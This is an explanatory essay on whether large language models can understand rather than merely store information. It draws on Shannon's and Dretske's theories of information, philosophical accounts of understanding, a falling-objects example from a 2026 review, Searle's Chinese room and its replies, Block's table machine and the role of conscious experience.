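# Whether advanced AI systems can understand, not merely possess information

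## What separates understanding from information

The question of machine understanding is whether a computer system can grasp a subject or can only store and reproduce correct information about it. The distinction is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars of ancient philosophy argue that *episteme*, the Greek word usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding". Julia Annas, for example, reads Plato as saying that a person with *episteme* possesses various truths about a subject and also sees it as a system. The question became pressing for machines when large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, started to answer questions about medicine, law and public spending in fluent and often correct prose.

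An AI system can answer a question correctly because it understands the subject or because its training text contained something very similar, and the answer alone rarely shows which. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the system, such as a city council seeking advice on how to allocate housing or a health budget, because the council will eventually ask about a situation that no text describes.

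Information is, roughly, content that a signal, record or system carries about something, whether or not anyone grasps its meaning or implications. Understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another, well enough to say what would change if something were different. For example, a railway timetable carries the information that a train leaves at 8:15. A dispatcher who understands the service knows that this train waits for a connecting one, so she can say what will happen to it if the connection runs late. Most philosophers would accept something like this account, but they disagree about what grasping consists of, and whether a machine can understand depends on the answer.

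### Information

The modern theory of information began as a problem about telegraphs and telephones. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to work out how much traffic a channel could carry, and he set meaning aside on the first page as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The sender picks one message out of a set of possible messages, and the equipment has to cope with whichever one it turns out to be. When there are N possible messages, all equally likely, the information in one choice is

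log₂ N bits.

A message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information, as Warren Weaver pointed out in his *Introduction* to Shannon's theory. The theory measures information in bits, and one bit is the amount in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If all sequences are equally likely, a teletype machine with 32 symbols produces log₂ 32 = 5 bits per symbol, so "WATER" and "XQJZW" each contain 25 bits.

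Shannon also tested how closely statistics alone could approximate English. Drawing letters at random produced gibberish. Choosing each letter according to how often it follows the previous one in English produced strings like "ANDY TOBE SEACE". When he chose whole words the same way, the output included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", a phrase that could appear in a real sentence. The output resembled English more at each step, although the procedure never involved anything about writers or attacks.

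Shannon's measure gives the amount of information in a signal and leaves out what the information is about. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to supply the missing part. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from the fact that some events depend on others in a lawful way, as tracks in the snow depend on the animals that made them. His definition runs as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

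P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k stands for whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1. The k matters because the same signal can carry more to a better-informed receiver. If a chess player learns that her opponent's knight has not moved to one square, and she already knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all the other squares it could have reached except one, she has learned where the knight is. Someone who cannot see the board has learned only where it isn't.

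Dretske insists on a probability of exactly 1 mainly because he thinks information should survive copying. If 0.91 were enough, A could be 91% likely given B, and B 91% likely given C, yet the probability of A given C could fall to about 0.83. The information would be lost even though each step met the threshold. He also gives a simpler example. If somebody draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody knows that it is red. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one that defeats the project. The requirement is hard to meet in practice because real gauges sometimes stick.

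On Dretske's account, information exists whether or not anyone notices it or could extract it. Even simple objects such as fuel gauges and photographs therefore have information, but nobody supposes that a fuel gauge understands the car.

Dretske also held that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, likewise makes truth part of the definition: information about the world consists of data that are well-formed, meaningful and truthful. He did so partly to avoid a problem in an earlier theory. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap had measured the information in a sentence by how improbable it is, as log₂(1/p), which gives a self-contradiction, with p = 0, infinite information. If only truths count as information, a contradiction contains none. A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia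 of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) shows a drawback of requiring truth. A caterer expects guests, and exactly 200 will come. "There will be 201" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the caterer would much rather have the false statement. Floridi responds by distinguishing being informative from being information.

The dispute affects how we should describe a language model's errors. It helps less with the question of understanding, because true information is not enough for understanding, and an encyclopedia without errors understands no more than the fuel gauge does.

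### From knowing to understanding

Suppose a house burns down because of faulty wiring. A child asks why, and an adult tells her that the wiring was faulty. The example comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, and *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) uses it, as is usual, to distinguish understanding from knowledge. The child learned the cause from a good source, so she has the information, and on most theories she has knowledge too. But she could not explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. Nor could she say whether the house would have burned if somebody had switched off the mains, or whether the identical house next door is in danger.

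Grimm (2005), in a doctoral dissertation, locates the difference between understanding and information in how a person identifies what an outcome depends on. A person can do this by holding a true belief or taking somebody's word, but neither is enough for understanding, which requires grasping the dependence. "Grasp" is a metaphor, and philosophers have explained it in different ways.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig holds that a person who understands something grasps the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. The child has one isolated piece, which an electrician connects to others about current, heat, insulation and timber. Stephen Grimm places these connections in the world. He pictures a map in which each factor is a point that can take different values, and arrows show what depends on what. He calls such maps "mobile"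 because a mind that takes one up properly can change the value at one point and anticipate what will change, or stay the same, elsewhere.

James Woodward's version requires the performance but not the map. According to *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, Woodward reduces talk of seeing and grasping to the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" "What would happen if the mains were switched off?" is one such question.

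Alison Hills calls the relevant abilities "cognitive control". In her moral example, someone accepts on a trusted friend's word that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but only dimly grasps how the reason supports the conclusion. That person lacks the ability to manipulate the relationship between the two and draw a variety of further conclusions from it. In the fire example, the child would need to infer, without prompting, that damaged wiring puts this house at risk, and to make the same inference about a building nobody has mentioned. Car mechanics use this ability every day when they make sense of an unfamiliar engine.

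Finally, Daniel Wilkenfeld ties understanding to compression. Wei explains this as having a compact representation of a subject's relevant structure, from which one can recover facts about the subject, instead of a long list of disconnected facts. The electrician knows a few principles about what makes wires heat up and can work out the facts about particular fires when she needs them, without remembering each fire separately.

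Wei's own work turns the contrast into formal logic. Write t : p for "t explains p", and K for "the person knows". Knowing why p takes one explanation:

∃t K(t : p).

Understanding why p, in the logic Wei starts from, takes a further explanation, of why the original one explains:

∃t₁ ∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : p)).

The child has t₁, the wiring, but lacks t₂, something like "a damaged wire gets hot, and heat sets timber alight". Wei's newer system adds higher levels because understanding comes in degrees, which philosophers do not usually say of knowledge. A pupil who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round understands enough for a classroom but not for an astrophysics seminar. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) uses separate scales for how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how good the person's grounds for it are, with a threshold for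 understanding that depends on the context. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a person or machine understands therefore relies on an unstated choice of standard.

Grimm objects that requiring an explanation of the mechanism would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand why their eyes are watering (they are chopping onions) with no idea of the chemistry. Paulina Sliwa replies that such cases do involve understanding, just not a lot. Her reply belongs with the main rival to the ability accounts, the view that understanding is just a kind of knowledge. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces this view back at least to Aristotle: we may know that the coffee spilled, but we understand why it spilled when we come to know the cause. For Kareem Khalifa, to understand is to know a correct explanation, and any scientist who tests hypotheses already has the abilities that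 impress other philosophers. On this view, the child understands the fire a little and the electrician understands it better because the electrician knows more.

Cases of luck suggest that understanding and knowledge may differ in kind, not just in degree. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose history book about the Comanche is full of errors, and whose dyslexia happens to turn every one of them into a truth. He thinks she could come to understand the subject, though nobody would say she knows it. Pritchard finds this too generous, but he accepts a milder case, in which all the sources about a house fire are wrong except one, and the owner happens to consult that one. He holds that she understands why the house burned but does not know why. If he is right, understanding and knowledge are different states. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, disagrees, arguing that luck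 undermines understanding as it undermines knowledge, while Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, rejects the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Surveys of ordinary people's judgements about such cases have given only mixed support to the claim that people can gain understanding through luck.

The dispute matters in practice for machines because philosophers standardly define knowledge as involving belief, and whether a computer program believes anything is itself controversial. On a strict knowledge view, we can't settle whether a machine understands until we settle whether it has beliefs. An ability view doesn't have this requirement. Chen and colleagues suggest that a defender of the knowledge view could avoid it too, by allowing internal representations that are not beliefs but have the same explanatory content.

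Philosophers also disagree about how accurate understanding has to be. Scientists explain with frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents, neither of which exists. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik conclude that understanding can rest on falsehoods. Elgin compares such idealisations to a paint sample whose colour is slightly off but still gives the customer an idea of the shade. Michael Strevens explains their benefit differently. The ideal gas law sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, and he thinks this helps by showing that those forces make no difference to the behaviour the law explains. Both camps agree that a useful simplification can leave things out, but they disagree about whether the false part itself contributes to understanding.

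Nobody in this debate treats the feeling of understanding as a reliable sign of understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken.

### Language models and the question "Does S understand T?"

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The program cuts the text into tokens, which can be words or fragments (one common method cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts each list to reflect the surrounding text, so that "bat" loses its animal features if "baseball" appeared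 earlier. In training, developers run the network over enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and an automatic procedure changes the network's numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human raters' judgements of its outputs. They also train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Many current models also handle images and sound. The basic task is still recognisably Shannon's game with word frequencies, but Shannon's best sample used only one preceding word, while a language model uses everything in the document so far.

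People often argue about whether anything in that process amounts to understanding without saying what they mean. Chen and colleagues, a team of psychologists, a computer scientist and Stephen Grimm, don't defend an account of their own. They propose that every claim should fit the form "Does S understand T?", with both S and T specified. S might be language models as a class, one particular trained model, that model with a search engine attached, or the model together with the person prompting it, and the answer can differ among these. T could also be ambiguous: "language" could mean the meanings of words or the rules of English syntax. The speaker then has to say what "understand" means, and they offer two core accounts: having the right internal model of T, or having the right abilities. Either account can include a further requirement about the system's causal history or conscious experience,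 and the two can also be combined. Wilkenfeld's compression view combines them, since it requires both a compact representation and the ability to use it.

Their central example concerns two very simple programs. Each takes a number of seconds and gives the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a table of observed distances. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

d = ½ g t²,

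where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1 second that gives 4.9 metres, and for 2 seconds 19.6. The formula leaves out air resistance, so on the times that the table covers it can be less accurate than the observations. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all of these facts. Dr Benchmark says LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because he thinks the test score is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode says EQUATION does, because she thinks understanding depends on what is inside the program and the score is only indirect evidence of it. More tests of the same sort would not settle the matter, because the two scientists disagree about whether performance *constitutes* understanding or is *evidence* of it. Much of the public argument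 about language models involves a similar disagreement.

On an internal-model account, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time and the table does not, even where the two programs give identical answers. This account is hard to apply, because someone has to decide which internal features count, and the methods for detecting them in a large network work only under limited conditions. A feature can also be present without affecting what the system does. If a scan showed that a person's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but she got every problem about gravity wrong, few people would say she understood it.

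On the test items alone, an ability account favours LOOK-UP by seven percentage points. But people who build benchmarks usually take the score as a sign of some wider ability. For 2.5 seconds, a time that is not in the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Once success on new cases counts, this account also favours EQUATION. It is harder to say how wide an ability EQUATION's success shows. Good predictions for a vacuum might show an understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects where there is no air. More tests can narrow this down, but a finite list of results can never fully establish a general ability. High scores can also mislead when developers have tuned a system to the test.

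Woodward's criterion reveals another difference between the programs, which Chen and colleagues do not emphasize. The formula has a separate term for gravity, so replacing 9.8 with 1.6 gives the distance an object falls on the Moon, 3.2 metres in 2 seconds. Each number in the table combines the effects of gravity, air and everything else, and no operation on the table can separate them. Neither program can predict what would happen in thicker air. The dispute about accuracy also arises again here. By Strevens's standard, leaving out air does not harm the explanation of a falling hammer, because air makes little difference to its fall, but it ruins the explanation of a falling feather.

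The requirement about causal history concerns where the model or the ability came from. The paper's example is an image classifier that puts a picture into "class 949". That class is about strawberries because of the photographs used in training and because the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, the table is directly tied to real falling objects, and someone who cares about such ties might credit it with a narrow understanding of those objects in those conditions, though hardly of gravity. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, but someone presumably also drew on measurements to develop a formula that fits the world so well. Two people who react differently to LOOK-UP and EQUATION may simply be imagining different histories for them.

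It is unclear what the requirement about experience implies for a table and a formula. It applies more naturally to cases like grief or love, where someone who has never felt the thing plausibly lacks some understanding of it, and to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering in a language he cannot read. There is no accepted way to measure experience. Chen and colleagues suspect that even where experience matters, it matters as a cause of understanding: having loved may be the only way to build a good internal model of love, but the understanding would then be the model itself.

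The example shows that a less accurate system can be the better candidate for understanding, but it doesn't show where understanding begins. EQUATION amounts to one line of code, and many people who prefer it to the table would still deny that a pocket calculator running that line understands gravity. Hills could point out that it draws only one kind of conclusion, and Kvanvig could point out that it doesn't connect time and distance to anything else, such as orbits or tides.

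The same reasoning applies to tests designed for people. Examiners take a law graduate's high score on the bar exam as evidence that she can practise, because in people high scores tend to go with relevant experience and the ability to handle unfamiliar cases. Chen and colleagues cite a figure that places GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in the top tenth on that exam. But GPT-4 has no history of legal work, and someone would have to check separately whether its high score goes with the ability to handle unfamiliar cases.

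## Whether a program could understand at all

Some philosophers think that no computer program could understand anything merely by running, however it works inside and however well it performs. If they are right, we can know without examining a language model that it doesn't understand what it writes. The American philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument for this view in 1980, when the most impressive programs could answer a few questions about a meal in a restaurant.

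### The Chinese room

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer as a person would by using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts held that the program literally understood the story, a view Searle named "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds.

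Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He uses a rulebook in English to match incoming symbols with symbols to send out, identifying them by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. In time, the rules and his skill at following them improve until his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English. His answers in both languages look equally good to them, but he understands only the English.

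The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the narrow form of the argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a broader version, which relies on the difference between syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them) and semantics (what the symbols mean):

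1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, which is to say semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither constitutes meaning nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs alone neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The thought experiment is there to support the third premise.

Searle denies only that running the right program is enough for understanding. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might understand things, and that an artefact might too if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of a brain. He treats this as a matter for experiment, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees (he understands French better than German), but he thinks the computer has none, just like his car.

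### Systems and virtual minds

The most common reply to Searle, known as the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man inside it doesn't. In the story, the man acts only as the computer's processor, while the system also includes the rulebook, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper.

Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the steps in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know that a given symbol means "hamburger". Searle adds that the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. A stomach processes information at some level of description, but nobody wants to say that it understands anything.

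The answer that the man could memorise the rules assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. Jack Copeland, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, points out that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them on paper. The objection about the stomach is weaker than it looks. Someone could write a code that treats certain gurgles as Chinese sentences, but they would have to think of the sentences themselves, whereas a Chinese speaker who reads the slips from the room doesn't have to supply the answers.

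Searle has a stronger point when he asks for a positive reason to believe that the system understands. As far as he can see, his opponents' only evidence is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. The exchange leaves the burden of proof unsettled, because neither the man's ignorance nor the system's fluency shows whether the system understands.

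Several critics sharpened the reply by dropping the claim that the *room* understands. They say that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from the man and from the whole collection of man, paper and rules, as a video game character is distinct from the console. Marvin Minsky suggested this "virtual mind" reply in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, and David Cole later supplied most of its detail. Cole imagines a real conversation, with questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" instead of questions about restaurants. Searle's height and breakfast don't affect the Chinese answers. The same program might also converse in Korean, reporting different memories and denying that it knows any Chinese. One mind can't have both sets of traits, so any understanding there is must belong to somebody other than Searle.

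Searle's original paper comes closest to answering the virtual minds objection when it discusses the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle says that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". A defender of virtual minds would deny that the Chinese subsystem knows only this. The philosopher Tim Maudlin judged that Searle had not adequately dealt with the objection. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose sided with Searle. He imagined the whole population of India carrying out the computation and found it very implausible that this would produce a disembodied understanding without involving anyone's consciousness.

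Penrose appeals to implausibility, and Cole's argument is logically stronger. But it shows only that if the program creates understanding, that understanding isn't Searle's. Cole's examples also raise an awkward question about what the virtual speaker would understand, since its report of breakfast would describe a meal that nobody ate.

### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics concede that the room understands nothing, but propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols connect to real objects. Searle replies that this already gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know either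 fact and still doesn't understand any of the symbols.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this inference was poor. A man shuffling slips inside the robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection between a symbol and a hamburger, but it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which kinds were right. Harnad, in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), proposed testing for everything people can do with words and bodies together. He argued that such a test escapes Searle's argument, because passing it would require the ability to pick out the things that symbols refer to, but that no test can guarantee a mind. The robot reply therefore remains viable, but defending it means conceding that the program alone isn't enough for understanding.

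The brain-simulator reply imagines a different program, one that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker while she understands a story. According to this reply, if we deny that a machine running the program understands, we must also deny that she does. Searle responds by replacing the neurons with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to turn, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand. He concludes that the program simulates the wrong things about the brain, because it reproduces the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce mental states.

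This answer is less secure than his first one. In the original story he could report that he didn't understand Chinese, but nobody can make such a report for the pipes. The conclusion therefore depends on a feeling that plumbing couldn't understand, and many people would feel the same about a brain if they didn't already know what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty, an imaginary case in which surgeons replace a patient's failing neurons one at a time with devices that respond exactly as the old ones did, so the patient's speech never changes. Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that on Searle's view the patient would keep talking but at some stage stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say at what stage, or whether the patient would notice. To answer, Searle would need to explain which causal powers matter, and he says only that brains have them.

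He also considered a combined version, a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves just like a human. He agreed that we could not resist crediting this robot with a mind until we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour.

Paul and Patricia Churchland distrusted the intuition behind the whole series. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong because he waves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. The difference in speed between a man computing by hand and a modern computer is of a similar order. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and producing one token takes roughly two arithmetical steps per parameter. A man doing one step a second would need about 11,000 years for each token, and about a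 quarter of a million years for a sentence. Maudlin denied that slowness matters to whether a system thinks, and he may be right, but nobody has reliable intuitions about a system that slow.

### Block's table of conversations

While Searle was arguing that no program is enough for understanding, the philosopher Ned Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that would pass without having any intelligence, and argues that no behaviour is enough for intelligence, whatever the right program might be.

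Block imagines a team of programmers who write out every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party talks sense. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores all these conversations. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one, and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, it finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence. The machine does nothing else, and Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It works like LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, but with conversations as its entries.

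Block rejects the objection that any computer displays only its programmers' intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. But when the table produces a clever pun, someone on the team had already thought of that pun as a reply to that remark. He compares the table machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until someone notices how he does it. Unlike Searle, Block leaves room for a program that understands, but he insists that what happens inside it matters.

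Nobody could build the full table. Block cites an estimate by George Miller and colleagues that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences twenty words long, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour might take 100 such sentences, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations,

far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counts more carefully. If each message can have 500 characters, drawn from 95 symbols, there are 95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸, possible messages. Restricting the judge mostly to the 10,000 commonest words still leaves about 10³⁶⁷ for each turn. Over fifty turns that comes to 10³⁶⁷ multiplied by itself fifty times, or 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott prints a somewhat lower total, which doesn't follow from his own figures, though at this size it hardly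 matters.)

The size doesn't trouble Block, because he is attacking a definition, and a merely possible counterexample is enough for that. It does settle whether a real language model could be such a table. Suppose, generously, that a model has ten trillion parameters, or 10¹³, and take Block's low figure for sensible sentences. A prompt of just two such sentences can take

10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰ forms,

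which is 10¹⁷ prompts for every parameter. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the model has 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of storage in all, less than a fifth of a bit for each *one*-sentence prompt, and a single yes-or-no answer takes a whole bit. The training text can't fill the gap either, as it runs to trillions of words and not to anything like 10³⁰. Nearly all possible prompts of forty words have no stored answer anywhere, and the model has to compute its responses by reusing the same numbers across vast families of prompts.

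In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) reach the same conclusion from experimental work. Language models memorise some passages word for word, but researchers have found limits on how much they can memorise, and the models also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

This rules out a complete table but little else. People ask the same sorts of things repeatedly rather than choosing prompts at random from 10³⁰ possibilities, and many of their questions closely resemble passages in the training text. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who grants that models go beyond their memories but thinks they mostly fill in between familiar examples and fail when a case is really new. Counting possible prompts can't refute that view. Computing an answer also doesn't amount to understanding it. An eight-digit pocket calculator, for example,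 can add any of 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers without storing the sums.

Some philosophers doubt that the table would prove Block's point even if someone could build it. McDermott argues that if programmers or actors had to imagine every conversation, the table's replies would come from their minds. But if cognitive science one day produced a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table by working out in advance its response to every possible input. McDermott thinks that anyone who would credit the original program with a mind should hesitate to deny one to the table. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings.

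McDermott's point is a fair warning against judging a system by its simplest description. "It just looks things up" may leave out all the intelligence that went into the entries, just as "it just predicts the next word" leaves out whatever a network has to compute to predict well. The point is less convincing as a defence of the table itself, because the program that generated the converted table did the computing, and the table only stores the results.

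### What language models change

Searle's argument can now be applied to real machines, and some writers think those machines refute it. Marginal Revolution's *The Chinese Room Thinks* (2022) takes it as obvious that a current system reasons and doesn't merely remember, and treats the denial that it understands as little better than religious faith. It argues that the system understands even though no single artificial neuron does, just as no single neuron in a person's head understands anything. It also mentions that an AI will say yes if asked whether it understands.

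A system's own statements about whether it understands are very weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words. When asked about Searle, it answered that his argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text presumably contains many statements of both views.

The rest is the systems reply, applied to a much better system. But Searle stipulated in 1980 that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so better answers cannot refute him. If language models make a difference, it must be because of how they produce their answers.

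The journalist Robert Wright makes that kind of argument in *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, a 2024 essay in Nonzero. He claims that language models "fatally" undermine the Chinese room because they connect words to meanings. He asks the reader to place animals on a graph, with lethality along one axis and speed along the other. A rattlesnake might go at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). A language model places words in a similar way, along thousands of dimensions that it develops in training, and "shoe" ends up nearer to "boot" than to "tree". The rulebook in Searle's room has no such map. Some models also connect words to pictures, so someone can point a phone at an apple and ask what it is, then what desserts to make with it. Wright concludes that these systems have syntax and also the semantics that Searle said programs lacked.

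Searle has a good answer to this, so "fatally" is too strong. His argument applies to any formal program, including a map made of numbers. The man in the room could receive "tiger" as a number, look up its coordinates, multiply and add, and send out another number without learning anything about tigers. The pictures raise the same issue as the robot with a camera.

Wright has nevertheless found a weak spot in the argument, the claim that the Chinese subsystem has only rules about which squiggle follows which. That describes a language model badly. Between input and output, the model has a structure that places tigers near other fast and dangerous animals, and it uses that structure to choose its answer. Someone can still deny that such structure is meaning, but they now need an argument about what meaning requires, and can't just point to the man's ignorance of Chinese.

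Roman Krzanowski's *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (2025) contains perhaps the best current case for Searle's conclusion, though he says he isn't reviving the Chinese room. On his view, to understand is to be answerable to how things are. A person who believes that a bridge is safe has made a commitment, and the belief is mistaken *for her* if the bridge falls down. She can recognise the error and respond to reasons. A language model, as he describes it, adjusts probabilities, and only its readers treat the output as true or false. In his thought experiment, a model trained on grammatical but meaningless text becomes just as fluent, and nothing in its procedure registers the difference.

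The example shows that fluency isn't enough for understanding. But a model trained on meaningful text may still gain something from the text being about something, because such text contains regularities that the nonsense lacks. Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a model's being trained to predict the next token that predicting tokens is all it does. Krzanowski concedes that a commitment to truth could in principle emerge from a complex enough organisation. He thinks current models lack the mechanisms for it, a claim that has to be checked by examining the models.

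Most of these disputes arise from different accounts of understanding. If understanding is purely an ability, the room understands Chinese by stipulation, because it can answer every question a native speaker can, including questions about what would have happened if the cook had been more careful. Searle has to reject such views from the start. His story will persuade people who already think understanding requires something more than ability, but others will still wonder what more is required.

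### Understanding as something felt

The man in the room obviously lacks the experience of Chinese making sense. Searle mentions consciousness only in passing in his 1980 paper (Wright says, wrongly, that he never does), and his argument there doesn't depend on it. By 2010 Searle was describing the conclusion as being about both consciousness and "intentionality", the philosophers' word for the property of being about something. The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks this is the real lesson of the thought experiment.

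There plainly is an experience of understanding. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the news in French. Both hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ because only Jacques hears the sounds *as* a report about something. David Bourget goes further and identifies grasping with a conscious state. In a 2017 paper, he considers a completely colour-blind person who believes, on good authority, that ripe tomatoes are red. Bourget thinks she believes this without grasping it, and he argues that she lacks the experience. An inability to draw enough inferences from the belief wouldn't explain her failure to grasp it, because she may know the whole science of colour and draw more inferences than the rest of us.

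The example works best for colours. It is much less clear what experience someone would need to grasp that interest rates affect rents, or that a prime number has exactly two divisors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone seems to understand without the matching experience. You are asked for the sum of 5 and 7. You have the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14, but whatever in you does the arithmetic adds 5 and 7, and you say "12". If you did this with every question, other people would have excellent grounds for saying that you understood the questions. We also credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words without first establishing what it is like to be a toddler or a dog.

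If understanding requires consciousness, then a being that behaved exactly like a person but had no inner life would understand nothing, and nobody could tell. The requirement may still be correct, but someone who adopts it can't use any ordinary test of comprehension to decide whether a machine understands.

The requirement is most persuasive when the subject is a feeling. A doctor who has never lost anyone can know how long grief usually lasts, how it affects sleep and appetite, and which remarks make it worse, but a widow might still say that he doesn't understand. People say similar things about hunger. Frank Jackson gave the classic version of this idea in a 1982 thought experiment. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.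 Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts, though he later changed his mind.

Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities rather than a new fact. She can now imagine red, remember it, and recognise it without instruments. On this view, her new understanding is a kind of know-how that people usually get through experience. Lewis allowed that there could be other ways to get it in principle, such as precise enough surgery. Earl Conee objected that someone who can't visualise anything would still learn what red is like while staring at the tomato, so the knowledge can't be the same as the ability.

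The ability reply lets us ask what exactly a person who has never felt grief or hunger gets wrong about it. If the doctor can predict what will comfort the widow and notice when she is hiding distress, he seems to understand a good deal about grief, though not what it is like. If he keeps failing, his lack of experience is a likely explanation, which fits the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that experience may matter as a cause of understanding. A machine that has read a million accounts of hunger has a source of information that no doctor has, but it lacks the memories a hungry person uses to judge whether an account seems true. Whether the accounts can make up for the missing memories will depend on the question.

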